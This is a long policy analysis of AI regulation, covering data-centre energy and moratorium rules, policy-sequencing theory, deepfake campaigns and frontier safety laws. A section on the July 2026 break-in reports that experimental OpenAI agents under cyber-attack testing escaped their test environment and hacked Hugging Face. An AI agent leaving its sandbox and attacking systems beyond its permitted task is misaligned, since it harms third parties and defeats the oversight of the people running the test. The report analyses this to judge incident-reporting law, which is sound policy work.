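Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 limits how much energy a data centre may use for anything other than computing. A site that opens in or after July 2026 must reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE, total energy use divided by computing energy use) of 1.2 or lower, and older sites must reach 1.5 in 2027 and 1.3 in 2030. *Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024), a guide from the German digital trade association Bitkom, lists further duties to use renewable electricity, run an energy management system, enter data in a public register and inform customers. New sites must also reuse at least 10% of their energy, usually by supplying waste heat to nearby buildings, and the share rises to 20% for sites that open from July 2028. Operators are responsible for all these duties and can be fined for breaking them.

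The German government wants to relax some of these rules. On 24 June 2026 it adopted a draft intended to bring the Act closer to the minimum that EU law requires, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update* (2026). The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) reports that the limits for existing sites would rise to 1.6 in mid-2027 and 1.4 in 2030, and that new sites would have four years instead of two to reach 1.2. The Act would also apply only from 500 kW of installed IT power, instead of the current 300 kW of connected capacity.

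Bitkom (2026) argued that Germany had gone far beyond EU law, which requires only the reports and a cost-benefit analysis of using waste heat. AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the effects of automated systems, objected to the weaker limits in an April draft. It also objected to a plan to judge new buildings by the PUE they were designed for, which would have let operators comply without achieving that PUE in operation. The government seems to have accepted the second objection, because Gleiss Lutz writes that the June draft still uses an annual average, to the disappointment of many operators.

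A PUE limit restricts waste but not total consumption. Under a limit of 1.2, an operator may run a gigawatt of servers as long as cooling and losses add no more than 200 MW. PUE tends to improve as servers get busier, since some overhead is fixed. A frontier developer that keeps thousands of chips working around the clock may therefore find the standard easier to meet than a company with half-empty server rooms.

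### Pauses on building

Local governments can use their land-use powers to stop data-centre construction. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a proposed complex near the wells that supply the city's drinking water. Developers could still apply to build in other cities, and the ban did not restrict what they trained in existing data centres.

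No state appears to have enacted a data-centre moratorium by late August 2026, based on Bernard (2026), *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. The best-known proposal in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would go further by keeping its pause in place until Congress adopts AI safety laws.

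Texas came close to a statewide pause on new data-centre connections without passing a law. By August 2026 the grid operator ERCOT was considering requests to connect more than 474 GW of new demand, about 90% of them from data centres. The total was over five times the record demand on its grid. That would be more than seven times the average power that all the world's data centres drew in 2025, so many of these projects will surely never be built. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection and said none could move forward until it was finished, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

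ERCOT (2026) told the Public Utility Commission that it had stopped approving the final switch-on of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. It had also suspended Batch Zero, a one-time study of how the first large group of new users would affect the grid. Factories and other large users could still get approval, as could data centres between 25 and 75 MW, although some lawyers had read the governor's directive as covering every size. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested that projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's area, or with only their own on-site power, may also have been unaffected.

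ERCOT expected the pause to affect 17 large projects by the end of 2026, with a combined peak demand of 6,608 MW over five years. But data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 25–75 MW were exempt, and an April count had found 157 of them, totalling about 8,766 MW.

The governor wanted to know about each project's ownership, tax breaks, electricity, water, cooling and effects on neighbours. Ownership would probably interest a frontier regulator most, because it could show which company controls a site. But the governor did not ask what the computers would be used for.

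On 21 September Abbott added a pause on environmental permits. But according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, environmental groups noticed in October that some construction permits were still going through, and the state's environmental agency shut down its automated filing system. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, although ERCOT had not finished its audit. As of 28 November, the National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the Public Utility Commission plans to discuss them a week later. Abbott has since lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

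In the meantime, the Public Utility Commission let ERCOT keep sorting projects provisionally under Batch Zero rules that predate the audit. In September, ERCOT excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 GW of demand from Batch Zero and placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top category. Some developers qualified partly by formally declaring that they had ordered equipment or signed building contracts, and ERCOT can ask for proof during the audit.

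### What American legislators have proposed

Bernard, who tracks data-centre bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, found a sharp fall in the share of bills that offered or increased incentives for data centres. In a summer 2025 review, about 98 of 308 bills did so, or 32%. In the legislative sessions he labels 2026, some of which began in early 2025, about 54 of 473 did, or 11%. He classed almost 90% of the newer bills as trying to address or investigate the problems data centres cause, or as at least less enthusiastic about data centres.

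The fall is too large to dismiss, but the two groups aren't a clean before-and-after comparison, because the older review covered several years of bills and some from early 2025 may appear in both. The 90% category is also very broad. It includes almost every bill that isn't an incentive, from proposals for studies to proposals for bans. Some of the newer incentives were also meant to reduce harm, for instance by encouraging data centres to use their waste heat. Bernard left out local rules, which he thinks may have had more effect than state ones.

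Far fewer bills became law. By the end of July 2026, Bernard counted 47 enacted bills and adopted resolutions, all in the states. Sixteen put new rules on data centres, twelve included some data collection or a study, nine reduced incentives, and two increased them. His categories don't record how strict a law is or how many buildings it affects, and the count can't show whether construction slowed.

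The figures are also weak evidence of demand for frontier regulation. Bernard notes that some local activists oppose data centres because they dislike AI itself, but that state bills almost never reflect this motive and treat data centres as physical installations, whatever they are used for. At least 13 of the 43 data-centre bills in Congress mentioned AI in their titles, though some of those were in favour of it.

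### The energy use of a model

All the enacted measures above apply to buildings, the companies that develop or operate them, or the utilities that supply them. The EU AI Act instead has a rule on the energy used by individual AI models. Article 53 requires a company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU to keep technical documentation on it, which under Annex XI must include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A company that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

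The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, or to national authorities if they ask for it, but they don't have to publish the energy figure. The Act doesn't specify whether "consumption" means training, use or both. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, providers record the energy used for training in megawatt-hours.

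This duty binds frontier developers directly, wherever their data centres are, but it also binds providers of much weaker general-purpose models. A model falls under the Act because it can perform a wide range of tasks, whether or not it has any particular dangerous ability. A model's capabilities matter mainly for providers of free, open-source models, who are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The same annex already requires providers to record training compute and training time, so officials can find the scale of a training run there without estimating it from electricity use.

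## The case for starting with narrow laws

Laws on deepfakes and data centres cover little of what frontier developers do, but the case for starting with them rests on what a first law makes possible later. Frontier bills are hard to pass and would be hard to enforce, partly because few officials know the technology and courts have barely ruled on it. A narrow law that can pass this year might begin to change that. Hardly anyone sets out the whole argument in one place. Political scientists developed the theory, mostly in work on pensions and climate change, and a few campaigners and legislators have applied parts of it to AI.

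### What a first law might leave behind

To enforce a takedown law, an agency has to hire people who can read a platform's technical records and tell a real engineering limit from an excuse. It also has to set up a complaints desk and learn to word demands for documents so that companies can't evade them. If it were later given a frontier law to enforce, it would already have experienced staff, while a new agency would still be recruiting.

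*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar pattern in environmental policy. The California Air Resources Board regulated air quality for decades before it took on climate policy. By then it had expert technical staff and a long, sometimes tumultuous relationship with the legislature, and both helped. Germany's government founded its environment ministry in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, mainly to deal with nuclear safety, and the ministry had little experience of energy policy. In 1991 it took charge of a law supporting renewable electricity. Its staff drew on their experience with that law, and apparently not on their knowledge of reactors, to design the law that followed in 2000.

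Courts can settle what a law's words mean and how far its powers go. xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, for example, may help establish how much a state can restrict what a model generates. Even if Minnesota loses, drafters of a frontier bill could learn from the ruling which wording to avoid.

Officials learn what to ask for by running reporting schemes. If companies interpret a vague term to suit themselves, or withhold a figure as a trade secret, officials can tighten the next version of the form. Pahle and colleagues treat monitoring as essential for policymakers to learn from a flawed policy. By that standard, the TAKE IT DOWN Act is a badly designed first step because it requires no reports from platforms.

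Legislators and campaigners also get to know one another. A member who has sponsored one AI bill has aides who know the vocabulary and colleagues in the other party who have already voted for one. Voters may be linking AI issues too. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the Washington panel of 1 December that voters increasingly see AI, surveillance technology and data centres as connected, according to Keith.

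### Small steps and the supporters they create

The American political economist Charles Lindblom wrote the classic defence of small steps, *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). He imagined an official who must set policy on inflation. The official could rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then compare all possible policies and choose the one that achieves the most. Or the official could aim to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals and disregard the rest. Lindblom argued that the first method demands more knowledge and time than anyone has, while the second lets officials make a limited change, compare the results with their predictions and correct mistakes before they grow. A later assessment, *Incrementalism* (2015), found that his critique of comprehensive planning had held up well.

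The critique applies fairly well to AI. Anyone designing a complete frontier regime today has to guess which capabilities will matter in five years and which tests will detect them. Setting a 48-hour takedown deadline requires much less guesswork, and Congress can shorten it if it proves too long. But Lindblom's method works only when mistakes are small enough to correct, and it doesn't aim at a fixed goal. People who want a deepfake law to lead to frontier regulation also need to explain how one law changes the politics of the next.

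In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), the political scientist Paul Pierson reviewed research on that question, taking up an older claim that "new policies create a new politics". After the United States first made its Civil War pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand better ones. In countries where trade unions ran the unemployment funds, workers had a strong reason to join a union, and membership rose quickly and then stayed higher. According to the paper's abstract, policies can also change people's minds more directly, by giving them information and cues about what a problem is.

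A deepfake law might create supporters in both ways. Companies that sell detection software would profit from duties on platforms, and victims' groups would gain a role in reporting violations. People who had never thought of AI as something governments regulate might start to. It is less clear that these supporters would want a frontier law. A company that tests AI models probably would, but one that matches copies of photographs has no obvious reason to care.

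New policies can also mobilise opponents. In the early 1970s, the United States passed regulatory laws that applied across many industries. Executives who had seen little in common then formed or revived joint organisations such as the Business Roundtable. This example, which Pierson takes from the political scientist David Vogel, gives some support to starting narrow, because a law on nudify apps gives fewer companies a reason to unite than a law on AI in general does. Pierson acknowledged that nobody knew how common such effects were. Most of the evidence he reviewed came from individual cases, and historians are less likely to study cases in which a policy changed nothing.

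### What climate policy adds

Economists have long advised governments to price carbon emissions, but most governments began with subsidies and technology programmes. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) argues that this order helped California and the European Union overcome political resistance, because the early policies built industries with an interest in cutting emissions and made low-carbon technology cheaper. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) uses the political scientist Nina Kelsey's term "green spiral" for the resulting loop, in which a growing clean-energy industry supports stronger policy, which makes the industry grow further.

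Pahle and colleagues turned this into a more general model. They start with the barriers that keep a policy weak and ask whether an early measure can lower one, so that a stricter measure can pass later. The four kinds of barrier they describe have rough equivalents in AI policy.

| Barrier | How climate policy eased it | What a narrow AI law might do |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Support for wind and solar power made them cheaper | Create demand for testing and marking tools, which might then become cheaper |
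| Strong opponents, few supporters | Renewable-energy companies became a lobby, and heavy industry received exemptions | Bring victims' groups, electricity customers and testing companies into AI policy |
| Lack of expertise or authority | Existing agencies took on climate work | Train investigators and test legal powers |
| Free riding by other jurisdictions | States and countries linked or coordinated their policies | Little directly, though differing state laws might push Congress to act |

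In this model, the most restrictive barrier limits how strict policy can become, so lowering any other barrier has no immediate effect. If the main obstacle to a federal frontier law is a presidential veto, training more FTC investigators won't help one pass until a president is willing to sign it, though the training might make the eventual law work better.

Pahle and colleagues also set a demanding test for claims that a sequence has worked. Anyone making such a claim must identify a barrier, explain how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. Otherwise one law may simply have come after another. Their theory was published in a journal as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). Pahle then stressed in *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, an announcement from PIK, his research institute in Potsdam, that progress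 was "by no means an automatism". Policymakers have to think of policies as stages and design them accordingly.

Starting with narrow laws can fail if they create supporters who prefer them to the broader laws meant to follow. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable-energy companies opposed stricter carbon pricing because it would have replaced the subsidies they depended on. Meckling and colleagues also warn of lock-in, and of companies taking excessive profits from early programmes. An AI company that had built its products around a weak labelling rule might similarly oppose a stronger one. Some experiments also suggest that offering people a small measure can reduce their support for a larger one.

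Later research offers the theory moderate support. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) used documents and interviews with 19 experts to study the EU's emissions trading system and its renewable-energy directive. It found that earlier choices had helped make later policy stricter, both within each measure and between the two. Helpful choices could include controlling costs, compensating reluctant countries and encouraging officials to learn. But the two policies were chosen partly because a sequence was likely to appear there, and the interviewees were disproportionately German. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) looked at the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent order in the policies leading up to carbon pricing. The theory predicts such an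 order, but it could also arise because governments tend to do easy things first, whether or not these make the hard things easier.

Starting with mild policies may not make later ones any less severe. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the US economy to compare subsidies followed by penalties with a strategy that begins with penalties. To reach the same long-term cut in emissions, the subsidy-first strategy still needed penalties of a similar size later. Supporters of sequencing can reply that the early policy is meant to make the penalties politically possible, not smaller. Even so, the finding suggests that early measures shouldn't be treated as a substitute for part of the later ones.

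The biggest difficulty in applying this research to AI is that a deepfake law has less in common with a frontier law than climate policies have with each other. A wind subsidy and a carbon price aim to reduce the same emissions, and they often affect the same power companies. A takedown rule and a duty to test a model for biological risks have different aims and mostly bind different companies. The climate research therefore supports passing a weak frontier law and strengthening it more directly than it supports passing a deepfake law first.

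### From drug labels to drug trials

American drug law is a tempting precedent because it began with labelling rules and now includes one of the strictest approval systems for any product. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned false labels and required medicine labels to list certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol, morphine and cocaine. It did not require manufacturers to show that a medicine was safe or effective.

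The Bureau of Chemistry, part of the Department of Agriculture, enforced the Act with inspectors and laboratories, and courts soon tested its powers. In 1911, in a case about a supposed cancer treatment, the Supreme Court decided that the ban on false labels covered statements about what a medicine contained, but not claims about what it could cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning false claims of a cure, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, which was difficult. Supporters of narrow laws hope that court rulings will expose gaps that legislatures then try to close, as happened here, although Congress did not close this one very well.

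By the 1930s the bureau's drug regulators had become the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and its officials knew in detail what the 1906 Act could not stop. In 1933 they put together an exhibition of harmful and useless products that were still legal, and journalists nicknamed it the Chamber of Horrors. Officials also helped draft a stronger bill, but Congress argued over it for five years.

In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous solvent related to antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA sent nearly all of its inspectors to find the remaining bottles, and they recovered most of them. The agency could legally seize them because an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one did not. If the company had called the product a solution, the FDA would have had no case under the 1906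 Act.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year, 32 years after the first law. It required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and let the FDA refuse applications. Starting in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used this power to hold up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in thousands of babies in other countries. She judged the manufacturer's evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which kept the drug off general sale in the United States.

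Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, but his bill was losing ground until the thalidomide story reached American newspapers in July 1962. That October, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was both safe and effective, and to get FDA approval before selling it.

The first agency helped a good deal by supplying inspectors who could trace the bottles, a record of the old law's failures and much of the text of the new bill, but it couldn't secure a majority in Congress. Each later law passed only after a disaster, the first at home and the second mainly abroad. For AI, the encouraging reading is that a prepared agency can turn public alarm into a workable law within a year. But 32 years is a long wait for anyone who thinks the serious risks from frontier AI may arrive within this decade, and a strategy that depends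 on a disaster is worth little if the law was supposed to prevent that disaster.

Regulators also dealt with the same product and the same manufacturers as they moved from the labels on medicines to their safety. The closest AI equivalent to the 1906 Act may be a frontier transparency law such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to describe their own precautions.

### Agreeing on a law without agreeing why

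People who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about catastrophe have often treated each other as rivals. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that they cooperate through what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement. In such an agreement, people settle on a particular measure without resolving their deeper disagreement, because the matter is urgent and the disagreement won't end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example.

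Disinformation is one of the areas Stix and Maas suggest. One person may support a law on fake political videos to protect the next election, while another may support it because they think a society that can't tell what is true will cope badly with much more powerful AI. Other candidates include military uses of AI, manipulation by governments and companies, and rules on when researchers should publish work that others might misuse.

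Stix and Maas think policymakers listen more to a united community. In the 1970s biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on standards for genetic engineering, and their openness may have helped inform later policy. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and arguably lost an opportunity. These brief sketches can't show that unity made the difference, but the claim is plausible, because a legislator who hears two groups of AI experts dismiss each other's concerns has an easy excuse to do nothing.

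They also acknowledge three risks. Such an agreement may break down when AI changes, since nobody has worked out its limits. It may rest on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything, so they advise sticking to specific policies. And a quick agreement on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. With narrow laws, for example, both groups may settle for a takedown rule because it is the easiest to agree on, and never discover that they would both have supported a duty to test models before release.

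### The campaign against the deepfake supply chain

ControlAI, a London-based group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to build a measure of that kind. In late 2023 it had opposed exemptions for foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) in the EU AI Act. It then campaigned on deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024.

*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) went well beyond takedown. It describes a supply chain that runs from a small number of model developers to the billions of people who can use the technology. The proposal would have required everyone in the chain to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes, an approach the paper compares with how society deals with child sexual abuse material and malware. Developers would presumably have had to test their models, keep records and add safeguards that users couldn't easily remove,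 which is similar to the work that frontier laws involve. The proposal would therefore have established that developers answer for what their models can do, and it would have done so by targeting a harm that hardly any politician would defend.

An open letter in February 2024, "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain", made a similar demand. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, put it together, and the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The letter called for criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates or helps to spread harmful deepfakes, according to PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter*. It also said that software developers and distributors should prevent their products from making such fakes, and be liable if users could get round the safeguards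 too easily. Critch had earlier co-written a research agenda on AI as a threat to human survival.

The wider coalition was the kind Stix and Maas had in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists AI-safety organisations alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights groups. The union and the women's rights groups had good reasons to hold developers liable even if they never considered catastrophic risk.

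ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists among its results 64 supportive legislators in the United Kingdom, a motion in the Scottish Parliament, and draft bills for Britain and the United States, but no enacted law. The Future of Life Institute (2024) reported that in October 2024 the coalition and some members of the US House were still calling for liability that included AI developers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law seven months later, left developers out. The EU's ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes and Minnesota's law on nudification tools come closer to the original demand, but these accounts don't link either one to the campaign.

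ControlAI's record presents deepfakes as a harm worth banning in its own right. The idea that the deepfake campaign was a first step towards frontier law is inferred from who campaigned and what they wanted. In March 2025 the group began campaigning on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity combined, and it may have brought useful contacts and drafting experience from the earlier campaign. A better measure of the campaign's value to frontier regulation would be how many of the 64 legislators later backed such regulation, but ControlAI's record does not give that figure. By the time the group changed subject, the campaign had not won a law on developer liability, the issue that mattered most for frontier AI.

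### States as testing grounds

Utah legislator Doug Fiefia makes a version of the argument that depends less on campaigners. Keith reports that Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" at the December panel. Different states can try different rules, and Congress can build on the ones that work.

This fits only partly with Fiefia's proposal to leave deepfakes to the states and catastrophic risks to Washington. If states dealt only with deepfakes and similar harms, Congress would learn only about those harms from their experiments. To learn whether safety plans or incident reports work for frontier developers, Congress would need states to try those too, as his own bill would have done. He may see this division of labour as the eventual goal and state experiments as the way to reach it.

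State laws can also force Congress to act. Pahle and colleagues describe how differing state rules can hamper commerce until companies want a single national standard. At the panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained that some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it. He wanted one harmonised approach.

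Whether the states' work survives depends on what companies get in return for such a standard. Under the federal Clean Air Act, California can seek permission to set stricter vehicle standards and other states can copy them, and federal standards have repeatedly tightened as a result. Butler wanted Congress to do something similar for AI by finding the strongest state protections and matching them. Fiefia feared Congress would do the opposite, and objected to a proposed three-year bar on state laws in the federal frontier bill. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Such a bar would stop most of the state experiments his argument relies on, unless Congress had already adopted their results.

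## The case for regulating frontier developers directly

People who want to start with frontier developers can accept much of what sequencing theory predicts and still object to passing narrow laws first. Deepfake laws may train officials and win allies, but in the meantime the companies with the most capable models have no new duties.

Supporters of frontier laws argue that the same ability in a general-purpose model can be used to protect people or to harm them. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair them or help a criminal exploit them. A legislature can ban fake nudes because the picture itself does the harm, but it can't ban the outputs of a model that is good at hacking or biology in the same way, since an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. Supporters therefore want developers to measure such abilities and take precautions before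 anyone misuses them.

The argument also depends on timing, because some of the danger arises while a company is still training and testing a model. To learn how well a model can attack computers, testers have to ask it to try, and they may remove the safeguards that would make it refuse. The version they test can then be more dangerous than the one customers get. Employees may also use a model inside the company long before its release, and thieves may copy its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

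If both claims are right, a duty that begins when someone publishes an image, or when a data centre draws power, cannot address these risks, even with higher penalties for breaking it.

The claim about capabilities is harder to prove. American frontier laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No frontier model appears to have caused harm on that scale. The evidence for the claim about timing has been much better since July 2026.

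### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could attack computer systems. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that the testers had asked the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

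No deepfake law gave OpenAI a duty here. The agents published no sexual images, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act did not require anything to be removed. If the Act covered either company, it would be Hugging Face, which hosts user uploads and might count as a platform. The marking rules in California and the European Union were not yet in force, and they concern content a product generates for its users.

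Energy laws would have done no more. Under the EU's reporting rules, the data centre would have reported the agents' electricity use only as part of its annual total. Texas cuts a large site's power only in a shortage, and a local ban on new data centres doesn't affect tests in existing ones.

These laws may serve their own purposes well, but they can't stand in for frontier duties while legislators work up to passing some.

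California's frontier law, SB 53, was already in force, but it did not cover the break-in either. State officials said the incident fell short of the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Regulating the right companies is evidently not enough if the law defines an incident too narrowly.

### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, then a state senator, first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Eight California members of Congress opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.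 He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53. According to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), tech industry lobbying had weakened that bill too.

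SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A large developer must publish a framework that sets out which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and how it would respond to them. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish changes within 30 days. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks it has found in its internal use of frontier models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

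California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and bars them from lying about catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. The law doesn't require an outside audit. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

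The break-in fell outside the incident rule because nobody was hurt. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists major property damage, but none seems to have been reported either. An injury test spares officials many trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, which officials most need to hear about to prevent catastrophes.

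SB 1047 had no such test. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, in ways no user had requested, and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. Pho reports that Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the original bill.

In July, SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own framework. It may also have required the company's quarterly summaries to address the risk of agents escaping a test, if testing counts as internal use. Those summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had warned the state of anything similar.

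### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws have the same thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and model reports as identical to California's. Neither state requires an audit.

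New York differs mainly in speed and staffing. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will register large developers, charge them fees, write rules and publish an annual report on AI safety risks. The fees could pay for specialists whom a general budget might not cover. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

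Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in summer 2026. It uses much the same model, with the $500 million revenue test, the 72-hour deadline and New York's penalties. Developers report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to report begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't delay simply by declining to reach a formal conclusion.

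Illinois was also the first state to require outside audits. Each year a large developer must hire an independent firm with expertise in frontier-model safety to check its compliance and internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers are unlikely to build a separate product for each state.

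### The European Union's systemic-risk rules

The EU AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of their capabilities or reach. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act doesn't require an annual audit, but the code calls for independent evaluators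 in most cases.

The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with these duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, far more than an American state could seek for one violation.

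OpenAI signed the code, so the five-day deadline might have applied to the break-in. However, the Act regulates models that a company places on the European market, and OpenAI had not released the experimental models. The Commission treats the duties as covering a model's whole life, including development, but a test model that never reaches the market is a difficult case. The Commission also gained the power to fine only a few weeks after the July break-in.

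### The FRONTIER Act and other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would deal with unreleased models more clearly than the laws now in force. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and it went to two House committees. It divides developers above its 10^26 FLOP threshold into three tiers, and each higher tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

The lowest tier includes every such developer, whatever its size. Each developer must publish a report with each new model and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer enters the middle tier if over three years it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must then publish and follow a framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year. It must also send the Under Secretary summaries of catastrophic risks from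 internal use, normally every three months.

The spending test catches some companies that the state laws treat lightly. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would be in the middle tier, although its revenue would be far below the states' $500 million threshold. But if it had sold nothing, it would remain in the lowest tier, however powerful its models were.

The top tier is for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would judge whether a developer's framework and precautions are good enough, whereas an auditor in the middle tier checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The verifier would also report to the government at least every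 six months.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines precautions as "good enough" if they leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. That could be a permissive standard. Suppose a verifier estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model causes $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a model with $50 billion of expected benefits would pass easily, even though many people would refuse the gamble. The verifier would also have to estimate that probability, and nobody has a reliable method for doing so.

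If a verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could challenge the order in court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, compared with $1 million for most other violations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so the power would depend on one cabinet member's willingness to use it.

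The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if it causes no injury, so the July break-in would very likely have qualified. But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer has reason to believe an incident has happened. OpenAI made the break-in public on 21 July, apparently soon after connecting it with its own test, so a report filed by the deadline might have given officials little that they didn't learn from the news.

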